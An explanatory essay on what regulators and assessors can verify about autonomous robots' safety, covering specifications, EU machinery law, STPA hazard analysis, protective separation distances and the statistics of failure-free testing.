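# What regulators can and cannot verify about the behaviour of autonomous robots

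## What a reviewer has to check and what there is to inspect

An autonomous robot senses its surroundings, chooses what to do next and moves accordingly, without a person directing each step. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a framework for certification of reliable autonomous systems*, call a system autonomous if it can make its own decisions and act on them without human supervision and control. They add that the boundary is gradual, since a robot may plan its own path while a remote operator sets the destination. Such machines already sweep station floors and carry goods through warehouses, often close to people who are not trained to deal with them.

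A reviewer is anyone who judges on behalf of others whether an autonomous robot is safe enough, such as a regulator, an independent assessor or an accident investigator. This job is manageable for a conventional machine tool because the machine repeats a small number of movements that an engineer can list. A robot that chooses its own actions will eventually do something that nobody listed. The reviewer therefore starts from a specification, a written statement of what the robot must and must not do and under which conditions, and checks the robot's runtime behaviour, meaning what it actually does in use, against it.

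### The parts of a robot

Suppose a wheeled robot with one arm has to fetch a box from a storeroom shelf while a worker sorts parcels nearby. A laser scanner near the floor measures the distance to surrounding objects, cameras supply images, and instruments in the wheels and joints measure position and force. Perception software turns these readings into estimates, such as that the box is on the second shelf and a person is standing two metres to the left. An estimate can be wrong even when every sensor works, for instance if the software mistakes a crouching worker for a sack.

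Planning software then picks a route and a sequence of actions, such as driving up on the right, raising the arm and gripping the box by its sides. Motion control turns the plan into motor commands many times a second and corrects for a slipping wheel or a box that is heavier than expected.

In older robots, programmers wrote most of the control software as explicit rules. Many newer robots depend on learned controllers, which are software trained on data to perceive, plan or control movement. Vision-language-action models rely on learning the most. They turn camera images and an instruction such as "bring me the box" into movements, so a reviewer may find no separate plan to examine.

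The remaining part is the safety controller, a small and fairly simple computer with its own connections to the laser scanner, the stop button and the motor power. If the worker steps too close, the controller halts the robot whatever the planner has commanded. Because the controller is separate, a fault in the complicated software cannot disable the stop. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, describe a robot for inspecting radioactive areas of a nuclear plant. Its safety system runs in parallel with the control system and has to be physically separate from it.

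Stopping when a person comes near is a safety function, meaning that its purpose is to prevent or reduce harm. Robots also avoid people by ordinary means that are not classed as safety functions. In *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments*, Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues (2026) evaluated three service robots in German public places between 2023 and 2025, with the participation of experts in occupational safety and product certification. One robot, designed to collect litter in parks, had a depth camera and a bumper for detecting people, but only the bumper was part of a safety function. The camera detected most test objects but was not safety-rated, and a passer-by could not have known this from watching the robot steer around people.

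The maker's stated purpose counts in law too. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amends the EU's AI Act, ties the term "safety function" to what the provider intends the component to do, and excludes AI that serves only automation or convenience. The amended act keeps a second test, under which a component also counts as a safety component if its failure endangers people or property.

Engineers grade a safety function by its performance level, a letter from a to e in the standard ISO 13849-1 that reflects how often the function may fail dangerously. The level a robot needs depends on how severe an injury could be, how long people are exposed to the hazard and whether they could get out of the way. Level d, for example, means less than one dangerous failure per million hours. A million hours is about 114 years, so the level has to be calculated from data about components and circuits, because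 a few successful stops can't establish it.

### Three questions

A reviewer of the storeroom robot has to check whether the specification describes safe behaviour, whether the robot as built meets the specification, and whether it still does after months in use.

Suppose the specification is "stop when a person comes within one metre of the base". A robot that does this flawlessly can still hit someone with a box held at the end of an arm longer than a metre. The fault is in the specification, so testing the robot against it will not reveal the problem. Specifications also rest on assumptions. Farrell and colleagues describe a common pattern in which some properties of a system are guaranteed only if others hold. These assumptions can become false without anyone noticing when a robot moves to a new place. Memmesheimer and colleagues point out that industrial standards for detecting people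 are mostly based on healthy working adults who have been introduced to the risks, whereas a park also contains small children. They also mention indirect harms, which a specification limited to collisions would not cover. For example, a litter robot might collect somebody's medical supplies, or push over a charcoal grill and scatter the embers.

A reviewer has to check whether the robot as built meets its specification, and models of the robot can mislead. In one case collected by Farrell and colleagues, engineers wrote 20 requirements for a robotic arm that grasps space debris, then checked them in simulation and on a physical testbed. Some requirements that appeared satisfactory in simulation ran into the limits of the real hardware. In a plainer example, the panel measured the park robot's collision forces at 0.3 metres per second, the target speed of its autonomous mode. The panel also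 noted that the mode in which a person steers the robot remotely was faster and exceeded the acceptable impact force.

The answer may have changed again months later, because parts wear, the maker sends new software, or someone rearranges the shelves. In the German trials, the panel dropped the safety tests from its final round of field trials on the ground that the robots had not changed. But Memmesheimer and colleagues also describe the robots as continuously developed configurations, and acknowledge that nobody had systematically recorded the exact software versions. The robots may well have been the same in every way that mattered for safety, but nobody can confirm this from the records. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that the AI Act's assessment procedures presuppose an examination at one point in time, of a system whose behaviour stays within the boundaries that the examiner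 assessed. Such procedures are rather poorly suited to a system that keeps changing.

The gap between specification and runtime behaviour can take three forms. A robot may meet an unsafe specification, fall short of a sound one from the start, or meet a sound one on the day of approval and depart from it later. Evidence that rules out one of these is often no evidence against another. For example, a thousand successful stops at one metre do not establish that one metre is enough.

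### What there is to inspect

According to Memmesheimer and colleagues, an outside safety assessment typically has two phases: a review of design documents or source code, and practical experiments on the robot. Reviewers have somewhat more material to inspect than this, and each kind has its own gaps.

A reviewer can first inspect the design documents. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires makers to compile a technical file containing a description of the machine and its intended use, the risk assessment, drawings, the protective measures and the results of calculations and tests. The file shows which hazards the maker considered and which device carries out each safety function, as with the park robot's bumper. It should also state the operating limits, meaning the tasks, places, people and conditions for which the maker or an assessor has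 judged the robot safe. Some makers add a safety case, a structured argument that links the evidence to the claim that the robot is safe enough. These documents cannot establish that the robot in use matches them, and they omit any hazard the maker did not think of.

Code that programmers wrote as rules is more exact. A reviewer can find the line that sets the stopping distance and work out what follows from it. The code does not show whether the scanner delivers the readings the programmer expected or whether the brakes are worn. Under the Machinery Regulation, a national authority can obtain the source code or programming logic of safety-related software only if it makes a reasoned request and needs the code to check compliance.

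Model weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training has set inside a learned controller. A reviewer who has the weights can confirm that the robot carries the same model that the maker tested, and can run that model on new images. The reviewer cannot find a rule such as "stop for people" by reading the weights, because no number or group of numbers is written as a rule. The law is poorly suited to weights. The European Union's Machinery Regulation defines source code as software in a programming language that is "unambiguous and understandable to humans", which hardly describes a table of weights. It seems unsettled whether an authority could instead demand the weights as "programming logic". For autonomous machinery whose safety depends on sensor data, the technical file must, where appropriate, include a useful description, though one written by the maker, of the system's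 capabilities and limitations, its data, and how the maker developed and tested it.

Test results show only how a robot behaved under the conditions of the test. In one run on a Munich lawn, the park robot picked up 16 of the 23 items that the panel had laid out. In a shorter run on gravel, with nobody in its way, it picked up all 15. It missed items on the lawn because it steered around people and because some bottle caps had sunk into the grass. A reviewer who received only the gravel result would have overestimated the robot. Favourable test conditions can mislead reviewers about safety too, and they are harder to notice in safety tests because failures are rarer.

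A reviewer who examines the robot itself depends less on the maker's account. The German panel pressed the emergency stop buttons and drove the park robot into force-measuring devices. To test the camera, it set up objects that stood in for a standing and a squatting five-year-old, a hiking pole and the chrome leg of a charcoal grill. The camera failed to detect the grill leg in at least one test. Physical trials like these are good at finding gross faults and forgotten modes of operation, but poor at finding rare failures. The panel found that the sweeping robot in a station underpass stopped in time for test objects and at the edge of a staircase. This showed that the stops worked that day, but the panel made no general calculation of the robot's functional safety, and the stops' failure rate remained unknown.

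Only records from use cover runtime behaviour over months. Their weakness is that the robot's own software usually produces them. During the lawn run, the park robot's log recorded 219 collected items. Most of the difference from the panel's count came from litter that was already lying in the park, but the software had also misclassified rotten leaves as cigarette butts. This limitation is more serious in the log of a near miss, because if the robot's perception failed to register the worker, the log will show an empty storeroom.

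Records may also not show why a robot acted as it did. Fisher and colleagues argue that certification sometimes has to consider why a system did something as well as what it did. They give the example of a speeding car, whose software may have had the wrong speed limit or may have chosen to speed up briefly as the best way to avoid an accident. Similarly, the storeroom robot could stop late because of a missed detection or because its plan allowed too little room. These faults would need very different repairs, even though the robot's movements would look identical.

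### Who checks, and when

The first reviewer is nearly always the maker. Under the EU's Machinery Regulation, makers by default carry out their own conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets the legal requirements before sale. The maker then signs a declaration of conformity, takes responsibility for it and puts the CE marking on the machine. The EU's reason for this is that the maker knows the design and production process in detail. That is true, but the maker also has the most to gain from a favourable result. The CE marking on its own is therefore the maker's statement and does not show that an outsider has inspected the machine.

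For some products, the law requires assessment by a notified body, an organisation that an EU member state has designated for this work, often a commercial testing company. It must not be the designer, manufacturer, supplier or user of the machines it assesses. The maker can have it examine a representative type of the machine, approve the whole quality system or verify a single unit, and the body's identification number then follows the CE marking. The Machinery Regulation makes this assessment compulsory for machine-learning systems that ensure safety functions and have "self-evolving behaviour", a term it does not define. The requirement covers only those systems, not the rest of the robot, so a learned planner with no safety function does not trigger it.

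Both makers and notified bodies rely heavily on harmonised standards, which are European technical standards that turn broad legal duties, such as preventing dangerous movements, into specific requirements. If a maker follows one, the machine is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. A maker may instead choose another solution and justify it in the technical file. Good standards save a great deal of argument, but those for autonomous robots are patchy. Fisher and colleagues found that most existing standards contained little, if anything, about autonomy and uncertainty, and the German panel found few, if any, that applied to robots in public spaces. Without a suitable standard, a reviewer has to decide what would count as adequate evidence before looking at any.

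Elsewhere a government agency makes the decision itself. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration reviews surgical robots before a company may sell them. The arrangement depends on where the robot works, and the rules for factories, hospitals and homes differ considerably and are changing. The Machinery Regulation replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027, according to *Standards and Safety* (2026), although the text adopted in 2023 gave the date as 14 January. The European Commission also has to add requirements for high-risk AI in machinery that apply by 2 August 2028.

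After a robot is sold, the work passes to market surveillance authorities, the national offices that police products on the market, and, after an accident, to investigators. Unlike earlier reviewers, they can examine months of actual use, but they still depend on the records the maker kept. The European Union requires makers to keep the technical file for at least ten years and treats a missing or incomplete file as a breach in itself. If a member state finds that a product endangers people even though it meets every safety requirement, the state must require the company responsible to remove the risk, withdraw the product or recall it.

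## Turning "safe behaviour" into requirements that can be checked

Before a reviewer can test whether a robot is "safe", someone, normally the maker, has to replace that word with requirements that have numbers and conditions, such as how far from a person the arm must stop. The European Union's Machinery Regulation sets out a procedure for this, in which the maker determines the limits of the machine, identifies its hazards, estimates the risk from each one, decides which risks need reducing, and reduces them. The maker repeats these steps because a new guard or stop may create new hazards.

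### From operating limits to requirements

The operating limits come first because they determine where the maker has to look for hazards. For the storeroom robot, they might be boxes of up to 10 kg and 60 cm, a dry and level floor, a top speed of 1 metre per second, and adult workers who have had a short briefing. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the 2011 and 2025 editions of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots. It reports that the new edition drops the term "collaborative robot" and treats working alongside people as a property of the whole application, including the workpiece and the task program. This is sensible because an arm that is fairly harmless when carrying a cardboard box can be dangerous when carrying a sheet of steel.

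The limits must also account for reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use that departs from the instructions but results from "readily predictable human behaviour". Examples include sitting on the robot's base or hanging a jacket over its scanner. If the robot takes spoken instructions, misuse may be a single sentence, such as telling it to hurry up or to throw the box over. The limits must cover maintenance too, because a person clearing a jam works much closer to the arm than one sorting parcels. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the 2025 edition expanded the list of tasks an installer has to consider from 10 to 22, and the list now runs from commissioning to disposal.

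In the Machinery Regulation, a hazard is a potential source of injury, and risk combines the probability of the injury with its severity. Severity is usually easier to judge, because a maker can estimate from a robot arm's mass and speed what it would do to a hand trapped against a shelf. Estimating probability involves a good deal of guesswork when a new robot chooses its own actions and has no accident record. In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) analysed MammoBot, a two-armed prototype that holds patients with little upper-body strength in position during breast X-rays. They graded each hazard as high, medium, low or a mere annoyance, without trying to calculate numerical probabilities. Such grades help a team decide what to fix first, but a reviewer can't compare them with a failure rate.

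The law also requires a maker to reduce risks first through design, then through protective devices, and only then through warnings. For the storeroom robot, slowing the arm therefore takes priority over putting up a sign that tells workers to keep away. If the machine learns, the risk assessment must include hazards from the way its behaviour is intended to evolve, but only those the maker can foresee when the machine goes on sale.

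Each requirement should state its assumptions. "The robot stops before it touches a worker" might assume a dry floor, sound brakes and a worker who is walking. A reviewer can check these one by one, and anyone who moves the robot to a wet loading bay can see that the requirement no longer holds there.

### Finding hazards with STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method of hazard analysis that examines the commands people and software give, and the circumstances in which each command would be dangerous. It can therefore uncover accidents in which every component works as designed, whereas traditional methods concentrate on parts that break. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains its four steps.

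An analyst first names the losses to prevent, such as injury to a worker, and then the hazards. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the whole system that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions, which is narrower than the legal meaning. For the storeroom robot, one hazard is that the robot moves while a person is too close for it to stop in time. Another is that it lets go of a box above floor level. The *STPA Handbook* warns against using the word "unsafe" to describe a hazard, because "the robot moves unsafely" only restates the problem. The analyst then reverses each hazard to get a constraint, such as "the robot must not move while a person is too close for it to stop in time".

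The analyst then draws a diagram of who controls what. In the storeroom, the worker instructs the planner, the planner commands the motors, and the safety controller can override the planner. Readings flow back from the scanner, cameras and joints.

In the third step, the analyst considers four ways each command could cause harm. The table shows these for the safety controller's stop command.

| What goes wrong with the stop command | Example in the storeroom | Requirement that follows |
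|---|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | A worker kneels behind a pallet, outside the scanner's view | The robot must slow to a crawl wherever objects block the scanner |
| The controller gives it and the stop itself does harm | The robot brakes hard with a raised box, which slides onto the worker | The gripper must hold the heaviest permitted box through the hardest stop |
| The controller gives it too late | A slow scanner reports the worker after the arm has begun to swing | The delay between detection and braking must stay below a stated limit |
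| The controller ends it too soon | The arm restarts while the worker is still reaching into the shelf | The robot must stay still until the worker has left and someone has confirmed it |

Finally, the analyst works out how each of these could happen. The scanner may send an old reading, or the controller may give the command correctly but worn brakes fail to carry it out. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) lists flawed assumptions and missing design requirements among the causes the method can help anticipate. Tests against the specification miss such gaps, which makes STPA valuable to a reviewer.

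Stefanakos and colleagues used STPA to analyse the mistakes that patients and radiographers might make at each of eight stages of MammoBot's work, and a related method to analyse technical faults. Many of the hazards they found came from bad timing or a misreading of the system's state, without any component failing. For example, a radiographer might accept the patient's posture before it had settled, or a patient might move before the robot had returned to a safe position. The team tightened all 19 of its original requirements and added eight. Under one of the new requirements, the robot must not resume after any interruption until it has rechecked the patient's posture and readiness.

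That is decent evidence that the method produces useful requirements, but not that it finds every hazard. The team worked from a model of the procedure and from expert opinion, with no clinical use to compare against. The *STPA Handbook* also acknowledges that STPA diagrams do not usually capture purely geometric relationships, such as how close two components are. This matters for robots because an analyst who looked only at the diagram could easily miss a long box sticking out beyond the gripper.

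### The "defined task and movement space"

Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, the control systems of machines that have self-evolving behaviour and operate with varying levels of autonomy must not cause the machines to act beyond their "defined task and movement space" (Annex III, section 1.2.1). The annex does not define this phrase.

A robot's movement space is easier to specify and check. A maker can mark the permitted area on a floor plan, add a maximum height and reach, and include the largest load the robot may carry. A reviewer can then measure whether the robot stays inside that space.

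The defined task is much harder to specify when a robot accepts an instruction such as "tidy up in here". The maker could list every permitted task. A reviewer could check such a list, but the robot would lose most of its usefulness. The maker could instead define a set of skills, such as gripping, carrying and putting down, and allow any combination of them. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a domestic robot, the Care-O-bot, whose users can assemble new behaviours from existing building blocks, with software support for verifying what they enter. But harmless skills can combine into a harmful task, such as carrying a kettle of boiling water over someone's lap.

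A third option is to leave the instructions open and define the task by limits on which objects the robot may handle, where it may take them, and how fast and forcefully it may move. This is probably the most workable option for a reviewer, who can test each limit whatever the instruction was. However, such limits do little to rule out harms that depend on meaning. For example, a robot could deliver the right kind of pill bottle to the wrong person while staying within every limit on weight, speed and place.

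The preamble to the Machinery Regulation partly supports a flexible reading. It describes machines that work on defined tasks in structured environments yet can learn new actions in this context, so new actions seem permissible as long as the task stays fixed. But the maker defines the task, and nothing in the clause prevents a definition as wide as "household assistance", which would exclude very little. The main restraint is indirect, because a wider task has more foreseeable hazards and the maker has to assess all of them. A reviewer who sees a very broad task and a short list of hazards has good reason to reject the file.

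The same section of the law requires the maker to establish the limits of the safety functions during the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules where this could lead to a hazardous situation, even during learning. For example, a robot may not learn a shorter stopping distance if that would endanger people.

### Working out one requirement

The requirement "do not hit a person" can be tested once someone has calculated how far away the robot must begin to stop. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people, supplied a formula for this distance, called the protective separation distance. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) gives it as Sp = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr. Hartmann and colleagues report that the formulas are now in Annex L of ISO 10218-2:2025. That annex is normative, so anyone claiming to follow the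 standard must apply it.

The next table applies the formula to a robot and a person approaching each other. The robot moves at 1.0 metre per second and the person walks at 1.6. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 to stop. The values are illustrative.

| Term | Meaning | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sh | How far the person walks while the robot reacts and stops | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 m |
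| Sr | How far the robot travels before it starts to brake | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 m |
| Ss | How far the robot travels while braking | Measured or calculated | 0.15 m |
| C, Zd, Zr | How far a body part can intrude before the sensor detects it, plus the errors in the person's and the robot's positions | Combined allowance | 0.17 m |
| Sp | Protective separation distance | Sum | 1.06 m |

The distance is measured from the nearest dangerous moving part, and even then the one-metre limit in the earlier example would be slightly too short for this robot.

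If the scanner and its software need a further 0.2 seconds to register the person, the required distance grows by 0.52 metres to 1.58 metres, because the robot and the person are approaching each other at a combined 2.6 metres per second. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* makes this explicit in its version of the formula, which multiplies the delays in the sensor and the control system by the sum of the two speeds. A reviewer should therefore ask how the maker measured the reaction time, and whether timing began when the person entered the scanner's view or only when the software reported a detection.

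Simple arithmetic can expose other weak points. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) applies the formula to a fast arm with a top speed of 5 metres per second, a stopping time of 0.1 seconds and a stopping distance of 5 centimetres. It gets a separation distance of 0.236 metres before allowances for intrusion and for error in the person's position. But an arm that braked evenly from 5 metres per second over 0.1 seconds would travel 25 centimetres, which would raise the total to about 0.44 metres. A reviewer would have to ask whether the three settings are separate limits that never apply at the same moment, which could explain the discrepancy.

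The assumptions about how fast people move deserve the same attention. The 1.6 metres per second used in the example is a default walking speed, and a running person exceeds it. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) cites another standard, ISO 13855, which uses 2.0 metres per second for a reaching hand or arm. That value increases the distance in the example from 1.06 to 1.22 metres.

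Makers have a commercial reason to relax cautious assumptions. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) points out that the classic calculation assumes the person moves at a constant speed and the closest approach comes only after the robot has fully stopped. In the paper's long simulation, a robot arm that followed this rule averaged 15% of its planned pace and finished 41 laps of its task. One of the paper's alternatives, which also accounts for the person's acceleration, finished 994 laps, although it strayed further from its planned path. Its safety depends on how well a sensor estimates acceleration, which is one more assumption for the reviewer to check.

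For some robots the formula gives only a rough bound. The stopping time of a walking humanoid depends on its gait and on how its software keeps it balanced, and the robot may itself be walking towards the edge of the protected area. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* therefore bases the distance on the longest stopping time measured, which may not be the longest possible, and does not present that distance as certified. The storeroom robot raises a different problem because, as Hartmann and colleagues note, ISO 10218-2:2025 excludes the mobility of robots mounted on mobile platforms. The physics is the same on wheels, but the maker has to justify the numbers rather than simply cite the standard.

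The result is still much better than "do not hit a person", because it is precise enough for software to check while the robot runs. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a team doing this for a ceiling-mounted robot in a simulated warehouse.

### How specifications go wrong

A specification can contain excellent requirements and still omit a hazard. Reviewers can trace each listed hazard to a requirement, and each requirement to a test, but these checks don't show that the list is complete. MammoBot's analysis covered physical dangers in detail but had only one category, annoyance, for non-physical harm. Stefanakos and colleagues say that a fuller version should include deep distress and violations of privacy or dignity. At best, reviewers can look at who took part. This team consulted radiographers, roboticists, lawyers and people with spinal injuries, who are likely to think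 of different hazards.

Assumptions can fail even when the rule built on them is reasonable. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how an autonomous taxi dragged a pedestrian across a San Francisco street. The taxi's perception software had misclassified the situation, and its planner began to pull over when the car should have stayed where it was. Pulling over is a sensible response to most problems on the road, but only on the assumption that nobody is in the way or under the car.

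Other requirements describe qualities that no sensor can measure. MammoBot's first specification called for "gentle, smooth movement". The revised version ties the limits on speed and force to things the robot can detect, such as an unexpected movement by the patient. This is better, but without numbers a reviewer could not yet fail a robot for breaking it. The first specification also relied on pressure or motion sensors to detect discomfort. The revision requires the radiographer to confirm that the patient is well before each exposure and, where possible, requires the patient's agreement. Asking the patient is probably more reliable than using a pressure sensor, at least if the patient feels able to say no.

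Where asking the person is impractical, engineers have to choose signs the robot can measure instead. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a robot that hands table legs to a person during assembly. It may let go only when the person's gaze, hand position and hand pressure are all correct. These are good signs that someone is ready to take the weight, but a person can show all three and still drop the leg. Tests can establish that the robot waits for these signs. Trials with people are needed to find out whether the signs are good enough.

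Meeting a precise requirement can also cause harm. MammoBot originally had to respond to the radiographer's commands in less than one second. A robot that always did so might have moved a patient who was not ready. In the revised requirement, the one-second countdown starts only after the robot has confirmed that the patient is ready and the posture is valid.

Errors are hardest to catch when a robot writes part of its own specification, as it does whenever it turns a spoken instruction into a goal. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has to bring a red book from a table to a sofa. A goal that specifies only that the book ends up on the sofa leaves out constraints on how the robot gets it there, so the robot could cross an area that the user wanted it to avoid. Similarly, a storeroom robot told to clear the aisle could stack the boxes in front of the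 fire exit, and its plan would still be formally correct because the aisle would be clear.

One remedy is to let a person inspect how the robot has interpreted an instruction. Quartey describes a system called LIMP that translates an instruction into explicit constraints, including constraints on order and avoidance, for a person to check. This helps only with constraints that appear in the translation, and a worker in a hurry may approve it without reading it. A reviewer sees the robot before anyone has given it these instructions, so they cannot check each translation. The reviewer can check whether certain constraints, such as keeping exits clear, apply to every instruction, and whether the robot refuses or asks when an instruction conflicts with them.

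## What testing can show, and how much of it is needed

A reviewer with precise requirements can run the robot and count how often it breaks them. Such trials expose obvious faults, but ruling out rare ones takes a much longer test record. For most safety functions, even 200 timely stops in 200 approaches are far too little evidence.

### The arithmetic of a clean record

If a robot fails dangerously at a constant average rate of λ times per hour, and its failures are independent, the probability that it runs for T hours without a dangerous failure is e^(−λT). A robot that averages one such failure per 1,000 hours has a 37% chance of running for 1,000 hours without one, so a failure-free record of that length is poor evidence against that rate. Its chance of running for 3,000 hours without one is only 5%. Setting e^(−λT) equal to 0.05 gives λ = ln 20 / T, or about 3/T, which is the 95% upper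 limit on the failure rate after T failure-free hours.

The 95% means that a robot with a failure rate above the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of producing this clean record. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) points out that this is very different from a 95% probability that the robot is good enough, which also depends on what the reviewer knew beforehand. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the equivalent limit for 99% confidence as 4.6/T. A single failure during the test raises the 95% limit from 3/T to about 4.7/T.

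The rule also works for separate trials instead of hours. The 200 approaches without a missed stop show, with 95% confidence, only that the robot misses no more than about one stop in 67. The next table applies the hourly version to the highest failure rate each performance level permits.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour must stay below | Failure-free hours needed (95%) | Time for 100 robots running day and night |
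|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 12.5 days |
| b | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 4 months |
| c | 3 in 1,000,000 | 1 million | 14 months |
| d | 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 3.4 years |
| e | 1 in 10,000,000 | 30 million | 34 years |

A fleet of 100 robots, each working one shift, or about 2,000 hours a year, would need 15 years to reach the figure for level d.

Makers avoid this wait by calculating the level from component data. This works for parts that wear out, but software failures come from design faults, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, and such calculations usually assume that the design is correct. For complex software, the calculation therefore omits the most likely cause of failure, and a test long enough to make up for this is often impractical.

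### Why fixing bugs and testing longer is not enough

Aviation engineers faced this problem first. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) consider a system that may fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights. Engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure. The paper also examines whether engineers could save time by fixing each bug as it appeared and extrapolating the improvement in reliability. For one experimental program, the trend implied that they would have to remove 23 bugs, and that the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

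Bug-fixing has diminishing returns because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, which leaves the rare ones. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. They also calculate that, if the only evidence is t hours of running without a failure, the chance of another t hours without one is only 50%. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of getting through the next 10,000 without one is 1 in 11.

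The best-known application of this arithmetic is to self-driving cars. In the United States, 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that autonomous cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. This is the best case, because any death would increase the distance needed. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

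Testing can show more about less serious events. Reported injuries are about 70 times as frequent as deaths, so a few million miles could be enough to compare injury rates. Similarly, a reviewer might learn a lot within months about how often storeroom robots bump into people. Using those results to estimate how often the robots crush hands would require a further argument, since bumps and crushed hands may have different causes.

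### How much earlier evidence can save

In a mailing-list post titled *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Jones (2025) quotes Strigini as agreeing that Kalra and Paddock's conclusion holds when the only evidence is accident-free driving. Reviewers usually have other evidence too, such as design documents, analyses and earlier tests. Conservative Bayesian inference is a method for quantifying such evidence.

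Ordinary Bayesian statistics requires an assessor to say, before the test begins, how probable every possible failure rate is, which hardly anyone can do honestly. Zhao and colleagues' method requires the assessor to state only how confident they are that the car already meets an ambitious engineering target, and how low a failure rate could possibly be with current technology. The method then uses the least favourable set of prior beliefs that fits these statements.

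In the main example, the target is a car 100 times safer than human drivers, but the test only has to show that it is as safe as they are. An assessor who is 90% confident before road testing that the car meets the target needs 69 million miles without a death, instead of the 275 million needed when earlier evidence is not counted. An assessor who is 10% confident needs 476 million, so counting earlier evidence can also lengthen the test. The same formula can be applied to level d, with a target of one dangerous failure per 100 million hours. An assessor who starts out 90% confident then needs about 750,000 hours without a dangerous failure, or ten months for 100 robots running day and night. One who starts out 10% confident needs 5.2 million hours, or almost six years.

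Justifying the 90% is the difficult part. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from a simple, separate safety system that engineers can verify by conventional means. The storeroom robot's safety controller fits this description, but its learned planner does not. A good track record helps less than it appears to. According to Littlewood and Strigini, someone who knows only that a development method has succeeded all n times it was used should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes would give 90%. But a success here means a product that met the target, and establishing that for even one earlier robot could take the same years of operation that the assessor hoped to save.

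### When the assumptions fail

These calculations rest on three assumptions that are doubtful for robots: that test conditions match those in use, that the software stays the same, and that somebody notices every failure.

Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the software must receive inputs in exactly the same proportions in use as in the test, because a single new input can cause failure. They describe a developer who assured assessors that some software did not depend on satellite positioning. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working as intended. A long record without failures in places with good reception would not have revealed this dependence.

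A robot that moves to a new place can need much more testing, even when the new place seems no more dangerous than the old one. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has driven the required 69 million clean miles in one city and is about to start in another. If the assessor is 99% confident that the second city is no riskier, the car needs about 19 million more clean miles there. If the assessor is only 80% confident, it needs about 170 million, more than the first city required. Much the same applies to a storeroom robot that moves to another warehouse.

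Consecutive hours of operation also tend to resemble each other, so they provide less evidence than their number suggests. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, calculated that if an assessor doubts that successive results are independent, the confidence a clean record can guarantee rises at first as the record grows, then falls towards zero. This is because a very long clean run could reflect a long spell of easy conditions, such as six months in a quiet aisle.

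Few makers will leave a robot's software unchanged for 3.4 years, and *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts test results as evidence of reliability only for the software version tested.

Unnoticed failures make a robot look safer than it is. If its arm swings too close to a worker who is looking the other way, there may be no report. Even an accurate count of failures can mislead if it leaves out their type. Salako and Muhammad studied a monitor that decides whether to intervene in automated driving, and which can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. In one scenario, after a single failure, the assessor needed roughly a thousand times as many further failure-free decisions when the calculation took the type of failure into account as when it ignored it. With weaker prior evidence, no number of failure-free decisions could restore 95% confidence. A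 reviewer should therefore ask for the type and circumstances of each failure as well as the total.

### Staged scenarios and simulation

Testers can stage dangerous situations instead of waiting for them to occur. Suppose a worker steps out from behind a pallet in front of the storeroom robot once every 100 hours on average. To keep such accidents below one per million hours, the robot must fail in fewer than one of every 10,000 encounters. Showing this takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. Using a dummy on a rail, testers could run one trial a minute and finish in 500 hours, whereas that many encounters would take about 3 million hours to occur in normal operation. The result covers only this kind of encounter, and it depends on how well the dummy imitates a worker and on whether the estimate of one encounter per 100 hours is right.

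The choice of scenarios determines what a reviewer can conclude. A random sample of ordinary situations supports an estimate of the overall failure rate. Deliberately difficult situations find faults faster, but the robot's failure rate in them is not its failure rate in use. Importance sampling combines the two by testing rare, dangerous situations more often than they occur, then reducing their weight in the result to match their real frequency, so it requires knowing that frequency.

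Kolhar (2026), in *We know how to build smarter robots*, argues that listing test cases does not work for robots that learn by trial and error, because they have too many possible behaviours. Kolhar, a test engineer at the humanoid robot company Figure AI, recommends running many simulations with random and deliberately hostile conditions, alongside formal guarantees about what the robot must never do.

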